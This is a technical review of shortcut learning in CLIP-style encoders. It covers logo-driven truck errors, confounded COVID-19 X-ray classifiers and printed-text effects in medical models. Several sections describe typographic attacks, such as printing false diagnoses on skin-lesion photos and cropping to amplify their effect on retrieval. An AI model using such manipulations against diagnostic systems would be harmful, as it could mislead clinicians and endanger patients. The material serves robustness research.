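CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, which is 18 images. The other three models barely changed. The kind of error is stronger evidence than the size of the drop. With the logo added, CLIP's classifier made 78 errors, and in 43 of them (55.1%) it labeled another vehicle a garbage truck. That share would have been about 12.5% if the errors had been spread evenly over the classes, and it was below 15% for the other models.

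Only the logo changed between the two tests, so it must have caused the drop. The result also fits Kauffmann and colleagues' BiLRP analysis, which used only the embeddings. Switching off some of CLIP's text-sensitive features restored its accuracy, which also suggests that the logo caused the drop.

The effect is still modest. CLIP's classifier got 322 of the 400 images right even though nearly all of them had a misleading logo, so it must have relied mostly on the vehicles. The supplement calls CLIP the worst model on the images with logos, but CLIP is second in the paper's table, behind the supervised model.

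The experiment also doesn't show whether CLIP responded to the text in the logo. The classifier may have learned to recognise the logo's shape and position, as it would for any other mark. Researchers could check this by replacing the logo with a different word or with a textless patch of the same size. They could also try a similar-looking logo with another word, which should have nearly the same effect as the original unless CLIP is reading the text.

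### Fish and the people holding them

A second experiment, on 16 ImageNet classes of fish, found a shortcut that doesn't involve text and that CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins share. Many photographs of coho salmon show someone holding the fish. BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity between two such photographs mainly to the people's faces. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the people's bodies instead, and only the supervised model matched the fish.

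Kauffmann and colleagues used an object detector to select the test images showing people, and reweighted them so that common classes didn't dominate. Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% on all test images to 75.6% on these, SimCLR from 82.2% to 78.6%, and CLIP from 86.5% to 83.8%.

These figures are harder to interpret than those for the trucks, because the researchers compared different photographs instead of adding a person to the same ones. Accuracy also fell on the images without people. SimCLR scored 78.4% on those, almost the same as on the images with people, and CLIP scored 82.5%, lower than on the images with people. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse when a person was present. The errors give some further support. On images with people, over 70% of the errors made by SimCLR and Barlow Twins were guesses of the six classes that most often include people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised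 model.

### How far a BiLRP picture can be trusted

Kauffmann and colleagues show BiLRP results for a few selected image pairs. These pairs show that CLIP sometimes matches images by a logo, but not how often. An average over thousands of randomly chosen pairs would measure that. For the trucks, the classification test partly makes up for the small selection, because it covers 400 images that nobody picked for their BiLRP results.

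BiLRP also doesn't predict how similar the images would be without the text. In the X-ray example, the two stamps contribute 66% of the similarity. If someone erased both stamps and the relevance of the lungs stayed the same, the embeddings would become (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.3). Their dot product would fall from 1.09 to 0.11, but their cosine similarity would fall only from 1 to about 0.96, because the shorter vectors would still point in nearly the same direction. An image search based on cosine similarity might still rank the second X-ray first.

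In a real network, the relevance of the lungs might also change, since later layers can respond to the lungs differently once the stamps are gone. Finding out requires changing the image and running the model again. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) does this with a related method, which divides the similarity between an image and its caption among pairs of image regions and words. The researchers deleted image patches step by step and measured how far the similarity fell. Such tests need a control like the one Lin and colleagues used when they painted over text in web images.

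Kauffmann and colleagues supplemented BiLRP with t-SNE, which arranges embeddings on a two-dimensional map so that close neighbours stay together. They mapped the truck photographs along with copies that had an added logo. The images with and without logos formed separate clusters in CLIP's map but were mixed in the other models' maps.

A t-SNE map covers the whole dataset rather than a few chosen pairs, but the researchers had to know about the logo before they could colour the points by it. This makes t-SNE more useful for checking how prominent a known shortcut is, while BiLRP can point to one that nobody suspected.

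A cluster also doesn't mean that a classifier uses the feature its images share. In the maps of the fish photographs, images with people lay close together for all four models, including the supervised one. The supervised model's embeddings clearly reflected the presence of a person, but its classifier responded mainly to the fish.

### Are CLIP's image-to-image similarities meaningful?

CLIP's loss compares images only with captions, so researchers disagree about how much the similarity between two images means. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing images directly is a poor use of CLIP. Two photographs that are equally close to the caption "a cat" can be close together or far apart, and the loss doesn't directly control the distance between them.

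To test this, they replaced the query image in an image search with text. For each query image, they searched for an invented word that, when placed after "a photo of", made the text's embedding as similar as possible to the image's. They then compared this text embedding with the images in the archive. Averaged over 15 datasets, mean average precision, which is high when the correct images appear near the top of the results, rose from 39.2 to 41.2 for a smaller CLIP model and from 52.0 to 55.3 for a larger one.

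They derived the text embedding from the image embedding, so it can't contain more information about the picture, and they attribute the gain to CLIP's better match between images and text. The same replacement made zero-shot classification worse, lowering the smaller model's accuracy from 61.9% to 56.4%. They expected this because zero-shot classification already compares images with text.

*IsoCLIP* (Magistri, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with an analysis of the loss. Each CLIP encoder ends in a projection matrix, W_I for images and W_T for text. The paper shows that training pulls an image toward its caption through the product W_IᵀW_T. The other term contains W_IᵀW_I, but it relates each image only to itself and keeps the length of its embedding fixed. Yet the similarity between two images depends on W_IᵀW_I.

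They then split W_IᵀW_T into separate directions and discarded those that it stretches most and least. This raised the mean average precision of a CLIP model from 46.3 to 52.8 across 13 datasets. In a test with photographs of dogs and cats, the similarity scores of dog–dog pairs also overlapped less with those of dog–cat pairs. However, the change makes the model worse at finding images from a written description.

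*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) rejects the claim that the loss leaves image-to-image similarities unconstrained. Each image has a similarity to every caption. On a circle, an image 30 degrees from one caption could lie on either side of it, but its distance from a second caption usually settles which side. In the same way, an image's similarities to 512 suitable captions fix its position in a 512-dimensional embedding space. The positions of two images then determine their similarity to each other.

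The caption embeddings also change during training, so they aren't fixed reference points. In a supplement, Herzog and Wang prove that one can recover the image-to-image similarities without knowing the caption embeddings. The image–caption similarities determine the image embeddings up to an unknown symmetric matrix. Because every embedding has length 1, each image gives one equation for that matrix. With 512 dimensions, the matrix has 131,328 unknowns, far fewer than the 400 million images in CLIP's training data.

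The proof assumes that the image–caption similarities are known exactly and doesn't show how much small errors in them would matter. It doesn't contradict Magistri and colleagues' calculation, since the captions can determine the similarity of two images indirectly.

Herzog and Wang also question the experiments. In the dog and cat test, CLIP's image-to-image search scored 87.1, while DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, scored 81.8 and 84.3. The lack of an image-to-image loss can't explain CLIP's errors if models trained with one do worse. Herzog and Wang suggest that the task is ambiguous, because a dog and a cat on the same sofa have a lot in common.

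They think replacing an image with one invented word helps because it removes everything but the main object. They tested this with a simpler method that keeps only the directions in which the names of ImageNet's classes differ most and still compares images with images. The table gives the mean average precision over 13 datasets.

| Model | Trained to compare images? | Original | Image replaced by a word | Class-name directions only |
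|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | no | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP, larger | no | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | no | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP2 | yes | 58.6 | not tested | 64.4 |

The simpler method beat the invented word for every model, and it helped SigLIP2, which has an image-to-image loss, as much as SigLIP, which doesn't. It made CLIP worse at finding driving scenes with the same weather or time of day, as expected if the method discards everything except the main object. Herzog and Wang acknowledge that the experiments don't strictly disprove the other view. The SLIP results fit that view better, since SLIP has an image-to-image loss and gained almost nothing from the invented word. However, SLIP is a much weaker model than the others, so the comparison isn't clean.

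Herzog and Wang have the better explanation for most of these results. CLIP's image-to-image similarities combine many kinds of resemblance, and a user may want only one of them, but they aren't arbitrary. If Herzog and Wang are right, these similarities reflect whatever image–caption training rewards, including reading printed words.

The truck results don't depend on who is right. BiLRP explains the similarity the model computes, whether or not that similarity is a good measure of resemblance, and the classification test used trained classifiers instead of distances between images.

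Image-to-image similarities also matter inside some classifiers. Kauffmann and colleagues write the score that a linear support vector machine gives to a new image x as

$$f(x)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)+\theta$$

where k(x, x_i) is the dot product between the embeddings of the new image and training image i, and θ is an offset. The weight α_i is positive for training images with the disease and negative for those without it, or zero for images that the classifier ignores. If the same stamp appears equally often in both groups, its contributions can largely cancel, even if it dominates the similarity of individual pairs. If it appears mostly on X-rays of patients with the disease, the contributions add up, and a healthy patient whose X-ray has the stamp gets a higher score for the disease. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for this problem in PubMedCLIP.

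## PubMedCLIP and the labels on COVID-19 chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to detect COVID-19 from PubMedCLIP's embeddings of chest X-rays. The classifier scored 88.6% on their test set, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the X-rays of patients without the disease from one of their two data sources. The researchers attribute these errors to labels printed on the X-rays. All figures from this experiment come from the preprint of the study, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

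### Two collections of X-rays

The first source was ChestX-ray8, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its images come from a single hospital and predate the pandemic, so none of them can show COVID-19. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) describes the second source, which is available on GitHub. Its images come from journal articles and medical websites, and the X-rays originate from hospitals in 26 countries. Some show COVID-19 and others show different lung diseases.

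Kauffmann and colleagues split the images by patient, so no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. In the table, a positive image is one from a patient with COVID-19.

| | Positive, GitHub | Negative, GitHub | Negative, NIH | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 272 | 168 | 2,552 | 2,992 |
| Test set | 70 | 25 | 45 | 140 |

Every positive image comes from GitHub. In the training set, 62% of the X-rays from GitHub are positive, and none of those from the NIH are. Because the source and the diagnosis are correlated, which statisticians call confounding, a classifier can learn to recognise the source instead of the disease.

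In a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, the researcher Joseph Janizek describes "worst-case confounding", in which all the positive images come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another. Janizek says the usual corrections don't work when source and diagnosis are perfectly associated. Kauffmann and colleagues' data come close to this, because the 168 negative images from GitHub are the only training images that would be misdiagnosed from their source alone.

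A rule that used only an image's source, calling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative, would be right for 2,824 of the 2,992 training images (94.4%) and 115 of the 140 test images (82.1%). The actual classifier was right for 124 of the test images, only nine more.

The training procedure also penalized the classifier only slightly for getting the exceptions wrong. Kauffmann and colleagues weighted the images so that positives and negatives counted equally overall. There were ten times as many negatives as positives, so each negative counted about a tenth as much as a positive, and the 168 negative GitHub images had only about 3% of the total weight.

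Cohen and colleagues warn that their collection is biased and unbalanced, and that using it as an ordinary benchmark can give misleading results. They trained models on images from some continents and tested them on images from another.

### Ten false positives

The preprint reports results for the whole test set and for each source. Accuracy is class-balanced, meaning it is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images. The false positive rate is the share of negative images that the classifier called positive.

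| | All test images | GitHub images | NIH images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.6% | 75.2% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 40% | 0% |

The two false positive rates describe the same ten images. The preprint doesn't state this, but it follows from the counts. The test set has 70 negative images, 25 from GitHub and 45 from the NIH. Ten images are 14% of the full 70 and 40% of the 25 from GitHub, so the classifier made no mistakes on the negative images from the NIH.

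The positive images are also the same in both columns, since all 70 come from GitHub. The score drops from 88.6% to 75.2% because it no longer includes 45 images that the classifier always got right, not because the classifier did worse on new images.

The classifier gave 124 correct answers and made 16 errors. Ten of the errors were false positives, so the other six were patients with COVID-19 whom it missed. It therefore detected 91.4% of the positive images. Combined with a false positive rate of 40%, this gives a balanced accuracy of 75.7% on the GitHub images, slightly above the reported 75.2%. Kauffmann and colleagues may have averaged the results a little differently.

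All the errors are on images from one source, so the overall score depends on how many of the negative images come from that source. The next table changes only the mix of sources and assumes that the classifier's error rate for each source stays the same.

| Negative images from GitHub | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, as in the training set | 2.5% | 94.5% |
| 36%, as in the test set | 14.3% | 88.6% |
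| 100% | 40.0% | 75.7% |

A developer who tested the classifier on a random sample with the same mix as the training data would probably see a false positive rate of 2.5% and consider it excellent. Kauffmann and colleagues found the problem because they included more GitHub negatives in the test set and reported the results for them separately.

With only 10 errors in 25 GitHub images, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is wide, from about 23% to 59%. The difference between the two sources is much more certain. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 70 negative images, the chance of all ten landing on GitHub images would be about one in 120,000. This assumes that the images are independent, but they are not fully independent because some patients in the GitHub collection have several X-rays.

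The test set also has no positive images from the NIH. It can show that the classifier gives false alarms on GitHub images, but not whether the classifier would miss COVID-19 in a patient whose X-ray looks like one from the NIH. If the classifier treats the NIH's labels as evidence of health, the 91.4% detection rate would overestimate the chance of detecting COVID-19 in that patient.

### How a classifier inherits the shortcut

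PubMedCLIP's weights stayed frozen in this experiment, and the classifier received no explicit information about the labels on the X-rays. It could still learn to depend on them because of how a support vector machine uses its training images.

The classifier's weights w are themselves a weighted sum of the training embeddings:

$$w=\sum_i\alpha_i z_i$$

The classifier's score for a new X-ray is therefore a weighted sum of the X-ray's similarities to the training images, plus the offset θ. PubMedCLIP determines those similarities, and training the classifier changes only their weights.

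BiLRP can divide each similarity into contributions from pairs of regions, so the score divides in the same way. Leaving aside pairs that match a label in one image with the lungs in another,

$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k_{\text{lungs}}(x,x_i)+\sum_i\alpha_i\,k_{\text{labels}}(x,x_i)+\theta$$

where k_lungs and k_labels are the parts of the similarity that come from the lungs and from the labels.

An invented example shows the effect. A patient without COVID-19 has an X-ray with the kind of annotation common on GitHub. The lungs look more like those in the negative training images, but the annotation looks like those in the positive ones:

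| Compared with | Similarity from labels | Similarity from lungs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive images (GitHub) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Negative images (NIH) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the weights of the positive images add up to 1, those of the negative images add up to −1 and θ is 0, the score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the classifier diagnoses COVID-19. With the lungs alone, the score would be 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the classifier would correctly label the X-ray negative.

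Negative images from GitHub can correct this error, since they have similar annotations. Suppose their similarity to the new X-ray is 0.6 from the labels and 0.3 from the lungs, and that they make up a share g of the weight on negative images. The score becomes

$$f=0.7-\big[(1-g)\times0.3+g\times0.9\big]=0.4-0.6g$$

The score is below zero when g is above two thirds. If all the negative images came from GitHub, the labels would cancel out completely and the score would be −0.2 again.

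In the real training set, only 6% of the negative images came from GitHub. Their share of the weight was probably higher, because a support vector machine gives most of its weight to images that are hard to classify. If Kauffmann and colleagues are right about the labels, that share was still too low to cancel the labels' effect.

How much a classifier relies on a feature also depends on how strongly the embedding encodes it. A support vector machine balances errors on the training images against the size of its weights, and Kauffmann and colleagues got the best results with a setting that kept the weights small (C = 0.01). A feature that differs by 2 between the classes needs only half the weight of one that differs by 1 to have the same effect on the score. If PubMedCLIP encodes labels more strongly than signs of disease, a classifier with small weights will tend to rely more on the labels.

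Other linear classifiers that penalise the squared size of their weights, including the usual form of logistic regression, behave the same way. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where the study's authors work, calls base models such as CLIP a "single point of failure". But each classifier inherits the problem only if the labels also correlate with the diagnosis in its own training data.

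In a hospital that prints the same labels on every X-ray, the labels would add roughly the same amount to every score. The classifier might still rank patients sensibly, but its threshold would be wrong, so labels like those on the GitHub images would cause false alarms and labels like the NIH's would cause missed cases. The harm was probably hypothetical for COVID-19. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School in 2021 that clinical use of such X-ray models was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors mostly diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test.

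### Similar labels and the upper right corner

The formula shows that a classifier could inherit a reliance on labels. Kauffmann and colleagues examined both PubMedCLIP's similarities and the classifier's decisions to find out whether this classifier did.

The first BiLRP analysis used pairs of X-rays with the same diagnosis and source. The strongest connections were between annotations on the two images, not between the lungs. The annotations on NIH images were similar and in similar places, while those on GitHub images varied more.

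Two X-rays from one hospital are likely to have matching labels, so a reliance on labels would be easiest to see in pairs from a single source. It would also help to compare a negative image from the NIH with a negative one from GitHub. If the similarity fell sharply when the labels didn't match, that would suggest PubMedCLIP records little else the two images have in common.

They then plotted all the embeddings on a t-SNE map. The clusters followed the source of the images more closely than the diagnosis. Positive images gathered in particular areas, but many negative images from GitHub were in the same areas. One would expect such a map if PubMedCLIP represents X-rays mainly by their labels, but also if the two collections differ in contrast, cropping or patient position.

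Kauffmann and colleagues averaged the LRP heatmaps of the classifier's scores over all the images in each group. In the NIH images, the evidence against COVID-19 came consistently from annotations in the upper right corner. Annotations also contributed strongly to the evidence for COVID-19 in the positive images.

This suggests that the classifier learned to treat the NIH's labels as a sign that a patient doesn't have COVID-19, which could explain the ten false positives. Negative images from GitHub don't have those labels in that corner, so their scores may not drop low enough to be classified as negative.

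Unlike the BiLRP pairs, the averages cover every image in a group. But they work best for marks that are always in the same place, so labels scattered over different parts of the GitHub images would blur together. An upper corner can also contain a shoulder or the edge of the film, so evidence there may not come from the label.

It is also unclear whether PubMedCLIP reads these labels. Kauffmann and colleagues shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which would leave small print only a few pixels high. The model may be responding to a bright patch in a familiar place rather than to particular words. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because removing the features that CLIP uses to read words might not remove its response to a bright patch.

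### Were the lungs hard to tell apart?

The negative images from GitHub may simply have been harder to diagnose. In September 2020, the collection had 468 frontal X-rays with COVID-19 and 178 with other or unspecified kinds of pneumonia. The other kinds included SARS, infections with *Streptococcus* and *Klebsiella*, and a fungal pneumonia caused by *Pneumocystis*. Kauffmann and colleagues used a somewhat different selection, but many of their 25 negative test images probably showed pneumonia too. The NIH collection also includes many X-rays that show no disease.

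Pneumonias can look alike on an X-ray. Cohen and colleagues summarise guidelines from radiologists' organisations, which state that abnormal findings on chest images aren't specific to COVID-19. A classifier that responded only to cloudy lungs and not to any label might therefore do well on the NIH images and call many of the GitHub patients positive, which could produce the same ten false positives.

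This explanation doesn't account for the heatmaps, which would not highlight the upper right corner if the classifier responded only to the lungs. But both explanations can be true, since the labels might make the NIH images very easy to classify while the similarity between pneumonias causes most of the errors on GitHub images. The heatmaps show what contributes to a score, but the diagnosis might be the same without the label's contribution.

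The classifier's success within the GitHub collection is ambiguous for a similar reason. It labeled 91% of the positive images positive but only 40% of the negative ones, so it must have used something other than the source. That could be the disease, most obviously, or the patient's position. In the September 2020 version, 84% of the X-rays taken with the patient lying down were of people with COVID-19, compared with 59% of those taken from back to front, the standard view for patients who can stand. A model could therefore use position as a clue without detecting any disease.

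### Source differences other than text

Even without labels, a network can tell the two collections apart. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020), Maguolo and Nanni covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square, hiding most of the lungs, and trained AlexNet, an older image network, to identify the source. It separated GitHub images from NIH images with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image from one group above a random image from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

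They also trained the network to separate the GitHub collection from other X-rays, still with the centre covered, and tested it with other X-rays from a source left out of the training data. The AUC fell to 0.68 when that source was the NIH. For a collection of children's X-rays it was at most 0.42, which is worse than chance. The network had apparently learned to recognise the collections it had seen, which didn't help with a new one.

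A black square leaves most printed labels visible, along with the shoulders, borders and overall contrast. Dack and Dai (2025) removed much more in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to identify which of four large collections an X-ray came from. The four included the NIH collection but not the GitHub one. They took 100,000 images from each and converted them all to the same size and file format. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50. Guessing would score about 25%.

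| What the network could see | Score (average F1) |
|---|---|
| Area around the lungs, with both top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| Heart and lungs only | 99.0% |
| Outlines of organs and other structures only | 88.6% |
| Filled shapes of the same structures | 86.6% |

Dack and Dai blacked out the top corners of the X-rays because most markers appear there. The network hardly needed the markers, since it could identify the source of an image from the heart and lungs, and usually even from outlines, which contain no text, contrast or texture. The outlines may differ because the hospitals treated different kinds of patients or positioned them differently.

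The GitHub images probably differ from the NIH's in even more ways. Cohen and colleagues extracted many of them from PDF files and had no control over how publishers had processed them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, another public set of COVID-19 X-rays.

Erasing every label would therefore not remove the confounding in Kauffmann and colleagues' data, because a classifier could use another difference between the sources instead. But Dack and Dai trained their whole network to find such differences, while PubMedCLIP's encoder stayed frozen. Its embeddings may not record heart shape or lung texture clearly enough for a linear classifier to identify the source.

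Labels are difficult to separate from other differences whenever the two occur together. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* with a scanner whose images also had a printed "R".

### Is PubMedCLIP to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues tested their truck and fish classifiers with four image encoders but tested COVID-19 detection only with PubMedCLIP, so we can't tell whether another encoder would have done better on the same X-rays.

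DeGrave and colleagues trained supervised networks, rather than CLIP models, on X-rays from the same two collections. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose about a million-fold. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches raised the odds as much.

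A model can therefore learn to rely on labels from data like these even without CLIP. PubMedCLIP could still make the problem worse if it encodes labels more strongly than other encoders do, but showing this would require comparing them.

The origin of PubMedCLIP's sensitivity to text is also uncertain. According to BIFOLD, PubMedCLIP inherited it from CLIP. This is plausible because PubMedCLIP started from CLIP's weights, and CLIP responded to the logo on the garbage trucks. However, Kauffmann and colleagues report no COVID-19 results for the original CLIP. Later training on medical figures could have strengthened or weakened PubMedCLIP's sensitivity to text.

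The experiment used the version of PubMedCLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder. Eslami and colleagues also trained versions with a larger ResNet and a Vision Transformer. The ResNet-50 version did best on a set of medical image questions that were mostly about abnormalities, and the Vision Transformer version did best on a set that was mostly about which organ is visible. They suggest that a ResNet is better at finding local details and a Vision Transformer at capturing the whole image. If so, the two might also respond differently to a small stamp in the corner of an X-ray.

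### A test with the labels changed

Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to their truck photographs to see whether it changed the predictions, but they report no such test for the X-rays. An X-ray test would have two parts, because their explanation involves both the annotations on GitHub images and the absence of the NIH's labels.

Researchers would first erase the annotations from all 95 GitHub test images, and erase patches of the same size elsewhere as a control. Then they would paste an NIH label into the upper right corner of the original images. They would also train a second classifier on the 440 GitHub training images alone, so that the source could no longer predict the diagnosis.

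- If the labels caused the false positives, erasing the annotations or adding the NIH label should turn most of the ten negative. The NIH label should also make the classifier miss more of the 70 patients with COVID-19.
- If the cause was another difference between the sources, such as contrast, changing the labels should do little. The classifier trained only on GitHub images should make fewer false positives.
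- If the pneumonias were too similar in PubMedCLIP's embeddings, neither change should help much.

In the second part of the test, a classifier trained on 440 images might make more errors simply because it had less data, so researchers would need to compare it with one trained on 440 images from both sources. The X-rays, the code and PubMedCLIP's weights are public, so none of this would require new patients.

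## Whether medical training weakens the reliance on printed text

Medical training doesn't appear to make CLIP-style models ignore printed text. In the most direct test so far, two medical models responded to words added to skin photographs at least as strongly as the original CLIP did. There is also some evidence that a network still responds to printed labels after fine-tuning on X-rays, but this evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest.

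### Ultrasound images that cluster by their labels

Takeda and Sakai compared medical and general image encoders on eight sets of medical images, including brain scans, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to see which images each encoder represents as similar. They also trained a linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings and examined some of the classifiers with RISE, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and highlights the regions that raise the classifier's score when visible.

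One of the eight sets contains 780 breast ultrasound images from a hospital in Cairo. Takeda and Sakai show the map for LLaVA-Med, a medical version of the chat-style model LLaVA. Images with the printed words "BREAST" and "AXILLA" form two small clusters, and images with measurement lines form another. Takeda and Sakai report that every encoder they tested grouped the images this way. A RISE heatmap for a classifier built on LLM2CLIP, a general model that uses a large language model as its text encoder, also highlighted the words.

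The paper concludes that the encoders respond to what the words mean, because the images didn't cluster by "left" and "right". But the clusters could also reflect anatomy. A scan labelled "AXILLA" shows the armpit, where the tissue looks different, while left and right breasts look much the same. The heatmap is better evidence that the words matter, though it comes from a single general model.

Takeda and Sakai are inconsistent about whether medical training helps. In their abstract, they describe non-medical models as particularly vulnerable to printed text, but in the main text they report no significant difference between medical and non-medical models. The claim in the main text fits the evidence better, but they compared the maps by eye and didn't calculate how strongly each encoder grouped images by their text.

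They did measure classification accuracy. The table pairs each medical model with its closest general counterpart, and its last two columns give the average accuracy over all eight sets.

| General model | Medical model | Ultrasound, general | Ultrasound, medical | All eight sets, general | All eight sets, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | LLaVA-Med | 78% | 82% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| CLIP | BiomedCLIP | 78% | 74% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
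| SigLIP | MedSigLIP | 78% | 82% | 78.9% | 83.3% |

On ultrasound, two of the medical models did slightly better than their counterparts and one did slightly worse. The test set had about 156 images, so a four-point gap is roughly six images. According to *A Semi-Supervised Framework for Breast Ultrasound Segmentation with Training-Free Pseudo-Label Generation* (2026), 437 of the 780 ultrasound images show benign tumours, so a classifier that always answered "benign" would score 56%.

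These accuracies can't show which models rely on text, because an encoder may score higher by recording the printed words more clearly. Takeda and Sakai don't report how often each word appears with each diagnosis, and they left the text in place in every test.

### What an erasure test would need

A better test would erase the words and lines, recompute the embeddings and check whether the clusters disappear. Much of the software for this already exists. *BUSClean* (2024) describes a program that finds text and measurement marks in breast ultrasound images, and its developers tried it on the same 780 images. *Echo-DM* (2026) discusses several methods that remove such marks and reconstruct the tissue behind them.

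However, erasing text can leave traces. In *Inverse Scene Text Removal* (2025), a classifier detected with about 98% accuracy whether software had erased text from a photograph, even though people could not see the traces. An encoder might also respond to these traces, so the test would need to erase other parts of the images as a control.

The choice of erasure method may matter less. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) reports on software that removes patients' details from medical images and fills in the gaps. With each of three filling methods, a classifier identified the type of scan with an F1 score of at least 0.998. But telling a chest X-ray from an abdominal CT scan is easy, and a method that preserves this difference could still blur a small tumour.

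### Adding words to skin photographs

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Coupled or Independent?* by printing a false diagnosis in faint letters on each of 344 photographs of skin lesions. A photograph of a cancer might get the words "benign lesion, no malignancy", and a photograph of a harmless mole might get "malignant lesion, carcinoma present". They then compared the embeddings of the photographs with and without the words.

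Anything printed on a photograph can change its embedding, so they measured whether the embedding moved toward the meaning of the words:

$$\text{shift}=\cos(d,t)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\cos(d,t_c)$$

Here d is the change in the image embedding, t is the text encoder's embedding of the added words, and t_1 to t_n are the embeddings of control phrases with similar length and style but unrelated meaning. Image and text embeddings generally lie in different regions of the space, so Paul and colleagues first removed the direction that separates them. A shift of 0 means the image moved no closer to the added words than to the control phrases.

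| Model | Shift toward the added words | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| PubMedCLIP | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.44 |

Text of the same size, contrast and length that contained no diagnosis gave a shift of only 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Blurring or compressing the photographs gave 0.02. These changes moved BiomedCLIP's embeddings almost as far as the diagnostic text did (0.30 compared with 0.36), but in an unrelated direction. The models must therefore have responded to the meaning of the words, not just to something covering the skin.

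The comparison between CLIP and PubMedCLIP best isolates the effect of medical training, because both use the same type of Vision Transformer and PubMedCLIP started from CLIP's weights. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the result doesn't prove that medical training strengthened the response to printed text, but it gives no sign that the training weakened it.

BiomedCLIP's result is more surprising because its image encoder started from a network trained to predict ImageNet's class labels, which rarely requires connecting a printed word with its meaning. BiomedCLIP probably learned to read from its 15 million journal figures, many of which are charts and diagrams whose captions repeat the words in the picture. If so, medical training can teach a model to read, and starting from an encoder that can't read doesn't prevent reliance on printed text.

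All three models respond to printed words, but their ranking is less certain because the shift depends on the text encoder as well as the image encoder. A medical text encoder may separate "benign lesion" from the control phrases more clearly, which could produce a larger shift even if the image encoder recognizes printed text no better. Adding everyday words such as "taxi" to the same photographs would help check this.

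### How large the letters have to be

Paul and colleagues also varied the size of the text. When the letters were less than about 6 pixels high at the encoder's input, the embeddings moved no closer to the added words than to the control phrases. The effect rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then levelled off.

PubMedCLIP may therefore have been unable to read small labels in Kauffmann and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment. Letters 40 pixels high on an X-ray 2,000 pixels high shrink to about 4.5 pixels at the image size they used. But their version of PubMedCLIP had a ResNet encoder, so the smallest text it could read may be different.

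Cropping can make the text readable again. Paul and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to find the five most similar photographs in an archive, as a diagnostic system might to find comparable cases. When the encoder received the whole image, adding a "benign" message raised the share of non-cancer photographs among the five by 10 percentage points. When software first cropped the image to the lesion, which kept the letters larger, the share rose by 37 points. Cropping to show the disease in more detail may therefore also make a system easier to mislead.

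Printed words affect diagnoses in other medical models too. In *Dyslexify* (2025), adding words to images lowered the zero-shot accuracy of WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions, from 77.8% to 55.2% on one dataset. EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden, reports that Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that text in microscope images can distort general models' answers. That study doesn't show how the text changed the models' embeddings.

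The type of medical image may also matter. In *Dyslexify*, linear classifiers identified added words more accurately from the embeddings of an X-ray model than from those of WhyLesionCLIP. The paper suggests that the X-ray model learned to encode text from side markers such as "R" in its training images, which is possible but untested.

How well a classifier detects markers can also depend on which embeddings it uses. The model in *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) produces one embedding for the whole X-ray and one for each patch, and a classifier detected lead markers better from the patch embeddings. Testing only the whole-image embedding could therefore underestimate how much information about markers a model keeps.

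### An attention head that favours the corner

The evidence so far treats each encoder as a single unit. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the part of a network that responds to annotations on X-rays. They studied a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet without captions, not a CLIP model.

The network has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head draws information from image patches according to the weight it gives each one, and the weights of all inputs add up to 1. On the first X-ray that Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined, head 10 in layer 8 put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch in the top left corner, where the text "D CLINO" was printed. No other head was nearly as concentrated.

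They then examined 200 X-rays from Cohen and colleagues' COVID-19 collection and calculated a ratio for each one:

$$r=\frac{\text{mean attention to the }3\times3\text{ patches in the top left corner}}{\text{mean attention to the }6\times6\text{ patches in the centre}}$$

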